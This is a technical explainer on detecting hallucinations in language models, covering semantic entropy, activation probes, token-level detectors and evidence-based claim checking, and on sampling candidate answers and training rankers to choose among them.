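When a model lacks a fact, its guesses tend to vary, so a detector can sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) samples additional answers to the same prompt and tests how well they agree with each sentence of the original answer. It can measure agreement using word overlap, similarity of meaning, or a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

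In the earlier example, the model dates a bridge to 1912 in six samples out of ten, 1921 in three and 1931 in one. A detector that correctly counts contradictions gives the sentence "It opened in 1912" a disagreement score of 0.4, because four of the ten samples conflict with it. "It opened in 1921" gets 0.7. If the bridge opened in 1921, the detector is more likely to flag the true sentence than the false one.

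Semantic entropy, from Farquhar and colleagues, gives the question a single score instead. The program samples several answers, usually ten, and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "1912" and "The bridge opened in 1912" fall into one group. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. It then computes

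SE = −Σ_c *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c*. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. The discrete version uses each group's share of the samples, so it works without token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well.

For the bridge, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.31, 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23, which add up to 0.90. The total for ten answers can range from zero, if they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30, if they all have different meanings. Without the grouping step, ten answers in ten different wordings would also give 2.30, even if they all named the same year.

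Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using open-weight models such as Llama 2. It had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. It needs no labelled examples, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one answer, and the entailment tests add to that. Grouping can also separate answers that agree. Asked when a television service launched, Llama 2 gave "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The year does not entail the day, so the program counted two meanings and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

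Longer texts need another step, because two samples of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 minor public figures and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the program averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

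More recent results are less favourable. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.595 and approximations of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.579. A classifier that combined semantic entropy with 30 other features, such as whether answers stay the same when the question is rephrased, reached 0.825 in its best run. The developers of the combined method made this comparison, but it still shows that the 0.79 reported in 2024 does not hold for every set of questions.

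Training a classifier on agreement also gives uneven results. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) trains one on entailment and contradiction scores, both between samples and between the question and each sample. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.89 across answers from different generators, and barely changed with ten samples instead of three. The paper's headline figure of over 90% "average confidence" is the share of the classifier's verdicts on a question that agree with one another, not its accuracy.

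Agreement also becomes less informative as an answer gets longer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked long answers from four sizes of Qwen3 against the web and compared the first claim in each run of consecutive unsupported claims with the ones that followed. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. Once a model has written a false statement, what follows has to fit it, which narrows the range of likely continuations.

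### Why a consistent falsehood escapes

Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of zero whether they are true or false, because the formula uses only the share of answers with each meaning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "confabulations", errors that vary from one random sample to the next. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and misconceptions learned from training data.

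Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers in the test were inconsistent, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. It can fall below chance because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, so a right answer can at best tie with them, and it looks worse if its samples vary at all.

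Larger models still make self-consistent errors, which resampling cannot reveal. Tan and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families and found that, on science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

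### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. To train one, researchers have the model answer thousands of questions with known answers and save the activations at a chosen layer and token, a list of numbers *h*. A grader compares each answer with the reference and labels it 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The simplest probe then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

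*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

is high for the answers labelled 1 and low for the rest. Once trained, it needs only one multiplication per activation and no further samples. But it does need access to the activations, which users of commercial models usually lack, and each model needs its own probe.

Xi and colleagues trained probes of this kind on 10,000 TriviaQA questions for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They took the activations at the last token before the final answer, after the model had written its working. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers checked 700 of its verdicts by hand. They then tested the probes on new TriviaQA questions and on three benchmarks the probes had not been trained on. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

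| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Across both models and all four benchmarks, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence, and its AUROC and Brier score were better.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because only the probe had learned from labelled answers. When Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA labels to rescale Qwen's stated confidence, its ECE on that benchmark fell to 0.013, as good as the probe's. But on the other three benchmarks, the rescaled confidence still had an average ECE of 0.274, while the probe's figures in the table average 0.056. The probe's advantage is that its calibration carries over to new sets of factual questions. On a mathematics benchmark, it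 still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar probe much weaker, with an average AUROC of 0.687 that fell when the test questions came from a different dataset. They used the final layer and 400 training questions per dataset. Xi and colleagues chose from all the layers and got the best results about 60–65% of the way through the network. Performance on new benchmarks fell towards the output. Their choice of layer and larger training set may explain much of the difference.

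A model can also be trained to state confidence that approximates a probe's score, so users don't need access to activations. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence stated in thousands of the model's own answers with the probe's score, then fine-tuned a base model on the edited answers. For Qwen, the average ECE of stated confidence on the three unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from those it cannot, and it is much weaker at ranking answers to the same question.

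Probes can be trained on labels other than correctness. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict semantic entropy from activations, which avoids repeated sampling. Such a probe presumably misses consistent falsehoods too, since it is trained to predict a score that misses them. Tan and colleagues compared detectors on four models and two question sets and found that a probe trained on correctness can do better. The table gives the range of AUROC for each detector; the probes were trained on one question set and tested on the other.

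| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The method in the last row relies on different models tending to have different misconceptions. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore ran the first model's answer through a second model, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores, with the weight chosen on validation data. When the first model had 7 billion parameters and the second had 72 billion, the best weight on the first model's probe was zero. Even a second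 model with 3 billion parameters improved the combined score.

Misconceptions that models share remain hard to detect. Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in all four orders, the probe gave that answer an average probability of 0.67 of being right.

### Detectors that mark individual tokens

Token-level detectors score every token, so they can highlight a wrong figure or a faulty step in a page of mathematics. A single score for the whole page does not show where the error is. Some token-level detectors apply a linear probe to the generator's activations at each token. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TokenHD, which instead trains a separate small model to read the question and the finished answer. TokenHD therefore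 also works on text from models whose activations are private.

The labels come from other language models. Four "critic" models read each solution and list the fragments they mark as wrong. A program matches each fragment to the exact text of the solution, then labels every token inside it 1 and every other token 0. Each critic reviews a solution several times, and averaging its labels gives each token a score between 0 and 1. The program then combines the critics' scores, giving more weight to the critics that agree best with a small set of labels from stronger models.

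Wrong tokens are rare, so a detector could get a low training loss by giving every token a score near zero. Min and colleagues counter this by weighting the loss. If 5% of tokens are wrong, each wrong token gets a weight of 0.95 and each of the others gets 0.05, so both groups have the same total weight.

F1 measures performance on flawed solutions by combining the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 63.6 out of 100, up from 9.9 before training. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times larger, scored 55.1. On correct solutions, the small detector left 94.8% of tokens unflagged, and an 8-billion-parameter version left 98.7%. The small detector gives its scores in one pass, without writing out any reasoning. The reference labels came from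 GPT-5 and o3, so these figures measure agreement with stronger models, although human raters also rated the annotations highly.

The detector's performance depends heavily on its training data. The 8-billion-parameter version, trained only on mathematics, scored 64.6 on the mathematics problems but 49.4 and 41.3 on two programming benchmarks. Adding programming examples to the training data raised those scores to 73.6 and 70.2. The mathematics score also fell from 64.6 to 41.4 when the solutions came from Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of the model that had written the training examples, and more varied training data barely helped in that case.

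### Checking claims against evidence

All the detectors described so far rely on what some model has learned. Comparing an answer with documents adds outside information, so it can catch a falsehood that the generator repeats every time. This method splits the answer into claims, searches for passages about each one, tests whether a passage entails the claim, and combines the results.

An imaginary answer about the bridge reads: "The bridge opened in 1921 to a design by Anna Holt. It was the first bridge in the county to carry trams." A model splits this into three claims, replacing "it" with "the bridge" so that each makes sense on its own. The search finds a local history page that reads: "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1921. Peter Lang alone designed it. Trams crossed it until 1950."

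| Claim | Relevant evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1921. | It opened in May 1921. | Entailed |
| Anna Holt designed the bridge. | Peter Lang alone designed it. | Contradicted |
| The bridge was the first in the county to carry trams. | Trams crossed it until 1950. | Neutral |

The detector can report the share of claims that are supported, here one in three, or list the unsupported ones. A detector that tested the first sentence as a whole would reject it without showing that the date was right.

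In *OmniHallu*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much splitting text into claims helps when the text is paired with images, video or audio. Several specialised models check each claim against the image or recording, and another model weighs their results. Without splitting, a combined F1 score for supported and unsupported claims fell by 6.6 to 7.9 points, for example from 83.0 to 75.0 on image descriptions. The tests supplied the evidence, so the result supports splitting but does not show how well a system can search for evidence.

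Splitting an answer into claims can also lose content. The automatic claims covered on average 92% of the content in claims written by people, and the detector never checks what the split leaves out. Errors in checking also add up across claims. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of one another, it will reject at least one claim in 64% of perfectly accurate answers that contain 20 claims. Yang and colleagues define an output as hallucinated if it contains any unsupported claim. A detector that applies this rule is therefore more likely to flag an accurate answer the longer the answer is.

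Longer answers also take more computation to check. Three claims with five passages each need 15 entailment tests, on top of the searches. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to judge claims first and called the full set of checkers only when its confidence was low. This cut those calls by 66% with little loss of accuracy. A large language model can replace the entailment model and may catch subtler problems, but it takes more computation and can itself hallucinate, as *HalluScan* (2026) notes.

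The claim about trams is the hardest to interpret. A history of the county's tramways might confirm it. It would be a hallucination in a summary of the local history page, even if true, but in an answer from general knowledge, "neutral" means only that this page doesn't show whether the claim is true. A detector that merges neutral and contradicted claims into one "unsupported" label will reject true statements about poorly documented subjects, while one that accepts neutral claims will also accept inventions that nobody has written about.

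A neutral result can also mean that the search failed. It may have missed the right document, or found it but returned the wrong part. A page about another bridge of the same name could make a true claim look contradicted, and a false claim could look supported if the page repeats a common error.

Sánchez shows that models answer less accurately when they have to find the evidence among other documents. Six leading models answered 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, using tools to search and read the files. They were given either only the documents needed for the answer or the whole collection. With the whole collection, accuracy was 4 to 18 points lower and each correct answer cost 1.6 to 7 times as much. On questions that needed five linked look-ups, accuracy with the whole collection ranged from 38% to 71%. The grading method affected several of the study's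 conclusions, and the models were answering questions rather than checking claims. But a claim checker has to do the same searching, and when it finds nothing, its score does not show whether the evidence is missing or the search overlooked it.

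## Generating candidate answers

Best-of-*n* selection can only return an answer the model has sampled, so its accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the probability that at least one of the *n* sampled answers is correct.

For a single question, coverage depends on the probability *p* that one sample is right. One sample is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

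coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 30%, coverage is 83% with five samples and 97% with ten. If *p* is 1%, it takes 69 samples to reach 50% coverage. The formula is exact for one question because separate runs on the same prompt are independent.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) plotted coverage against the number of samples, up to 10,000 per problem. The tests included MATH (mathematics problems), CodeContests (competitive programming) and SWE-bench Lite (reported faults in real software).

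| Model | Test | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |

For most models and tasks, coverage *c* after *k* samples roughly followed the curve *c* ≈ exp(*ak*ᵇ), with constants *a* and *b* fitted to each case. Several attempts by a weaker model sometimes cost less than one attempt by a stronger model. Five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% at more than four times the price. Each project's own tests could identify the working fixes, but factual questions rarely come with such a test.

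High coverage can also come from luck. On a yes-or-no question, ten coin flips have a 99.9% chance of including the right answer. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, gets a MATH problem right about once in 370 samples. Only the final answer counts, so many of its successes may be guesses that follow faulty working.

### Why average accuracy overstates coverage

The formula gives the wrong result if *p* is a model's average accuracy over many questions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows this with 128 MATH problems from Brown and colleagues' data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves these problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would give coverage of 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%. Coverage calculated from each problem's measured solve rate is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

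Suppose a model is right 54% of the time on half the questions and never right on the other half. Its average is also 27%, but ten samples cover only 50% of the questions, and more samples add nothing. Smaller differences between questions also reduce coverage, because coverage rises steeply with *p* at first and then flattens, so the easier questions gain less than the harder ones lose.

Differences in difficulty also slow the approach to full coverage. If *p* is 50% for every question, ten samples miss about one question in 1,000, and 20 samples miss about one in a million. If *p* is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average is still 50%, but the share of questions missed is

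∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

which is 9% with ten samples and 5% with 20. Iyengar gives the general rule. If the density of questions near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p* raised to the power α − 1, the share missed shrinks in proportion to *n* raised to the power −α. The even spread is the case α = 1. With α = 0.5, which means more very hard questions, halving the misses takes four times as many samples.

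Researchers therefore estimate coverage for each question and then take the average. Brown and colleagues draw *N* samples, count the number *C* that are right, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that include at least one right answer:

1 − (*N* − *C* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*)

If two samples out of ten are right, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no right answer, so the estimated chance that at least one of five samples is right is 78%. The simple formula with *p* = 0.2 gives 67%, and it is too low on average.

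A model that almost never answers a problem correctly can still do so if it is sampled enough times. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on the 128 problems reached 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000, which is all but two of them. However, a ranker would then have to find a few right answers among thousands of wrong ones. Errors in the answer key can also lower measured coverage, and one such mistake kept Llama-3-70B-Instruct below 100% on a set of school arithmetic problems. Current models solve far more of these problems, but the same relationship between sample count and coverage applies to any questions that remain hard for them.

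### How much answers vary between runs

On easy questions, leading models nearly always give a right answer at least once in repeated runs, but not always on every run. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people could answer. In one, the model must say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form families of four closely related tasks, and the score depends on success across both repeated runs and the tasks in a family.

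The five best models were right on 96–98% of single attempts and solved every family at least once, but on average they solved only 85.8% of families on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result on this stricter measure, 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved every time by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

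These figures probably overstate how much answers vary on ordinary easy questions. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it in four attempts, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The gap also reflects differences between the variants, not just random sampling. Still, it suggests that on easy tasks a small pool would usually contain a right answer, which would be fairly simple for the ranker to pick out.

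For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same factual questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand and found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Some changes may also have come from updates to the chatbots or to the web pages they use.

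The other errors that Full Fact found look harder to fix by sampling. Chatbots presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. If the error comes from an outdated page or a missing caveat that affects every answer, ten candidates will probably share it.

### What makes candidates differ

The simplest way to get more variety is to raise the temperature. In the earlier example, the model gives 1931 a probability of 10% at *T* = 1. If the bridge opened in 1931, ten samples have a 65% chance of including the right year. That chance falls to 20% at *T* = 0.5 and rises to 88% at *T* = 2.

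Higher temperatures also make unlikely wrong answers more common. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared sampling with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. On hard factual questions, greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time on average, while a randomly chosen sample at *T* = 1 was right 13.3% of the time. A system that raises the temperature therefore needs a selector good enough to make up for the weaker candidates.

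Extra samples also produce fewer and fewer new answers. When Gekhman and colleagues asked Mistral-7B who wrote various works, the last 200 of 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the distinct answers found. Nearly all of those samples were repeats or answers the model was very unlikely to give again. If a model puts almost all its probability on one meaning, most samples will express that meaning in different words.

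Changing the prompt can change *p*. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared models' accuracy on the original wording of questions with their accuracy on paraphrases. Models answered some questions wrongly in the original wording but correctly in at least one paraphrase. The share of questions a model answered correctly in every version was always lower than its accuracy on the original wording. But each paraphrase also gives the model another attempt, so a fair comparison would sample the original wording as many times.

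Rewording the question should help most when the model has misread it. If a user asks about phones but means landlines, a system could request one answer about each kind of phone. But if the model has never encountered someone's birthday, rewording the question only produces another guess.

Retrieved documents can supply a fact the model lacks, which may explain why web search reduced errors on HALLUHARD. But models do not always use published corrections. When Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, several gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about those images and claims. Candidates generated from the same page can also repeat its mistakes, so using pages from independent sources should add more variety than rewriting one summary.

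### When a second model helps

A second model adds coverage if it can solve questions that the first misses. Suppose Model A is right 90% of the time on an easy half of the questions and never right on the hard half. Ten samples from A cover 50% of the questions. Model B is right only 20% of the time on both halves, but five samples from each model cover 84%. A third model that failed on the same hard questions as A would add almost nothing, however accurate it was on the easy ones.

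Iyengar gives the exact condition under which moving some of the *N* samples from model A to model B raises coverage. Let *p*_A and *p*_B be the two models' chances of solving a problem, and weight each problem by (1 − *p*_A)ᴺ, the chance that all *N* samples from A fail. Coverage rises if the weighted average of log(1 − *p*_B) is lower than that of log(1 − *p*_A). These weights favor problems that A is likely to fail, so a model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to another.

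Different models often find the same questions hard. For example, Iyengar compared how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solved each of the 128 MATH problems and found a correlation of 0.80. On 38 of the problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two models would have added 5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6. Across pairs of models on MATH and CodeContests, the estimated correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.96.

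Larger groups of systems can also all fail on the same problems. All 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified failed to solve the same 26 of its 500 software issues, and for 67 issues, fewer than 5% of the systems succeeded. This happened even though the systems often differ in their models, tools and instructions.

### Right answers that sampling misses

A model's activations can sometimes identify a right answer that the model almost never produces. Gekhman and colleagues looked for such cases in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the writers of particular works, which are facts that are hard to guess and have a single answer. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers to each question, and a judge compared them with the reference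 answer.

For each question, the researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured how often each score ranked the right answer higher. This measure is close to within-question AUROC. They compared a linear probe with three scores based on token probabilities: the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). They trained the probe mainly on questions the model could answer, using a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning which questions were easy.

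The probe did better than all three other scores for every model and type of question. On average, it ordered 40% more pairs correctly than the best other score. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong, and the researchers added the true answer to the pool. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1% and the probe to order every pair correctly.

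One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples, though the shorter "Volvo" did. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all four wrong ones, but gave the higher-scoring one a probability of only 47%.

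The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with each method of choosing an answer. Every method except greedy decoding chooses from the 1,000 samples.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random choice | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
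| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, with the true answer added if missing | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Oracle selection (coverage) | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing answers with the probe gave a 12% relative improvement over greedy decoding, or 2.5 percentage points. Adding the correct answers missing from the samples would have given a further improvement of about 40%, or 8.3 points, but a real system does not have those answers to add. The probe also scored about 21 points below the oracle. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that where the probe missed a correct answer, the model may have sampled it by guessing and lacked the knowledge the probe needed to recognise it.

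The researchers tested small models and, to save computation, used only one wording of each question. Another prompt might have produced some of the answers that 1,000 samples missed. The added answers came from a database, so they may have differed in style from the model's own, and a probe could in principle respond to that difference.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of this "hidden" knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, while the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.887. Because "yes" scored higher than "no" even for invalid conclusions, moving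 the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the activations.

The probe's advantage shrank from 0.076 in this model to 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter version, whose yes-or-no scores reached 0.980. Villuri and colleagues also found that ten features of the visible text can match or beat a probe on new data when models write their own answers. This strengthens the concern about style in Gekhman's added answers.

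However, their main test concerned logic, where the prompt contains everything needed to reach the answer. Gekhman's questions required the model to recall a fact, and the probe still beat P(True), which is also a yes-or-no score. P(True) was the best of the scores that did not use activations, so Villuri and colleagues may be right that it captures much of the same knowledge. It is a reasonable substitute for someone without access to a model's activations, but like the probe, it can only score answers already in the pool.

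## Training a ranker to choose among answers

When the candidates include a correct answer, the system still has to pick it out. Developers can train a ranker to do this on questions with known answers, then use it when the answer is unknown.

### From labelled answers to a chosen one

For each training question, developers sample several answers from the generator. They label each one right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer or, for code, by running tests. They then train the ranker to score right answers higher than wrong ones. For a new question, the system samples several answers and returns the one the ranker scores highest.

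Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in 2021 on school arithmetic problems. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes Cobbe's ranker as a language model trained both to predict the text of solutions and to classify them as right or wrong. Hosseini and colleagues collected training data in three rounds. In each round they sampled 16 solutions per problem, retrained the generator on the correct ones, and kept both correct and incorrect ones to train the ranker. As the generator improves, the ranker gets wrong solutions that are harder to tell from right ones. With Llama 2 and Code Llama models, accuracy on mathematics and programming tests was 4 to 17 percentage points higher than with earlier methods, though part of that gain came from the better generator.

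Errors in the training labels limit how good a ranker can be. Urlana and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones on 500 answers. Labels from exact matching against the reference answer agreed with the human labels 69.4% of the time, while labels from a language model given the reference agreed 89.4% of the time. A ranker trained on the exact-match labels would learn to give low scores to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

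The training answers should also come from the generator the ranker will work with. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained ranking probes on public sets of answers, in which many of the wrong answers were deliberately corrupted versions of right ones. The probes ranked those answers well, but in a small test on 16 questions, their AUROC was only 0.35 to 0.48 on answers the model had sampled itself, no better than chance.

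To measure a ranker, researchers can sample a large pool of *N* answers, sort it by score and calculate how often the top answer in a random group of *k* would be right. Hosseini and colleagues give the formula

best-of-*k* accuracy = Σᵢ αᵢ × (*N* − *i* − 1 choose *k* − 1) / (*N* choose *k*)

where *i* counts down the sorted list from zero and αᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each term counts the groups in which answer *i* has the highest score.

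If two of ten answers are right and the ranker chooses from groups of five, coverage is 78%, as calculated earlier, and picking at random would be right 20% of the time. If the ranker puts the right answers second and fifth, it picks a right answer in 70 + 5 of the 252 possible groups, so its best-of-five accuracy is 30%. If it puts them first and third, it does so in 126 + 35 groups, and its accuracy is 64%. Small changes near the top of the list therefore affect accuracy much more than the order of the rest.

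### Two training objectives

Training minimizes a loss, a number that falls as the ranker's scores improve. The two most common losses both use the function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.

Cross-entropy applies to each answer separately, with σ(*s*) as the probability that the answer is right. The loss is −ln σ(*s*) for a right answer and −ln(1 − σ(*s*)) for a wrong one.

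The Bradley-Terry loss looks at two answers together. It comes from a statistical model of contests, in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. For a right answer with score *s*⁺ and a wrong one with score *s*⁻, the loss is

−ln σ(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻)

Suppose the bridge opened in 1921, and a ranker gives "1921" a score of 2 and "1912" a score of 1. The order is correct, but σ(1) is 0.73, so the ranker also rates the wrong answer as probably right. The table shows the loss for these scores, for the same scores lowered by 1.5, and for the original scores swapped.

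| Score of right answer | Score of wrong answer | Cross-entropy, right answer | Cross-entropy, wrong answer | Average cross-entropy | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 1.22 | 1.31 |

Lowering both scores reduces the cross-entropy because the wrong answer is no longer rated as probably correct. The Bradley-Terry loss stays the same, since the gap between the scores is still 1.

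The choice between Bradley-Terry and cross-entropy loss matters when a ranker trains on many questions. We can write any score as *d*(*x*) + *a*(*x*, *y*), where *d* depends only on the question *x* and *a* also depends on the answer *y*. Bradley-Terry loss depends on *s*⁺ − *s*⁻, the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse one. When both answers belong to the same question, *d* cancels, so learning which questions are easy does not reduce the loss. Learning *d* does reduce cross-entropy loss, but it doesn't help the ranker choose between answers to one question. A system that must also decide whether to answer at all needs *d*, so Bradley-Terry scores need separate calibration before they can be used for that decision.

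Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, average the Bradley-Terry loss over every pair of a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. If 48 of a problem's 64 sampled answers are right and 16 are wrong, that gives 768 pairs. The loss never compares two right answers, so it doesn't force an arbitrary order on them. Problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong have no pairs, so they aren't used in training.

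Hosseini and colleagues also used pairs, but with direct preference optimisation. This method scores a solution *y* to a problem *x* as β ln(*V*(*y*|*x*)/*G*(*y*|*x*)), where *V* is the probability that the ranker gives to the text of the solution, *G* is the probability from the model before this training, and β is a constant. The ranker therefore needs no separate output for the score. Training with these scores in the Bradley-Terry loss makes right solutions more probable relative to wrong ones. The resulting rankers were better at selecting solutions than ones trained with Cobbe's classification objective, at least when the researchers trained only small add-on modules instead of the whole model.

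### What preference labels reward

Many requests have no reference answer, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the ranker on those choices. WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that searched the web before answering, is an early example. Its ranker, a reward model, predicted which answers people would prefer, and the system returned the highest-scoring of up to 64 candidates. WebGPT also had to collect references while it browsed, which made its claims easier for people to check.

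Preference labels record what raters chose, and raters often cannot tell which answer is true. Imagine a set of comparisons between a plain, correct answer and a longer, more polished one that contains a false date. Raters spot the false date in 30% of cases and otherwise pick the polished answer. If *d* is the score of the wrong answer minus that of the right one, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

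−0.7 ln σ(*d*) − 0.3 ln σ(−*d*)

This is lowest when σ(*d*) = 0.7, which makes *d* about 0.85. The ranker that fits the labels best therefore scores the false answer higher. More labels of the same kind would only make that ranking more certain. Best-of-*n* selection then does worse than picking at random, because it selects the most polished answer in the pool.

Labels that record correctness avoid this problem, but a ranker can still learn style from them if style correlates with correctness in the training data. For example, wrong solutions to puzzles are often longer because the model tries one idea after another. Preferring short answers would then lower the training loss but fail on questions where the right answer needs more explanation.

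### Rankers that read text, and rankers that read activations

A separate reward model reads the question and the answer as text, so it can score answers from any generator, including commercial models whose activations are private. It requires another pass over every candidate, often through a model with billions of parameters. Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a solution the score of its weakest step, so a solution whose steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.90 scores 0.30. Choosing among eight solutions this way beat a majority vote on average across seven sets of reasoning questions, for both families of generators tested.

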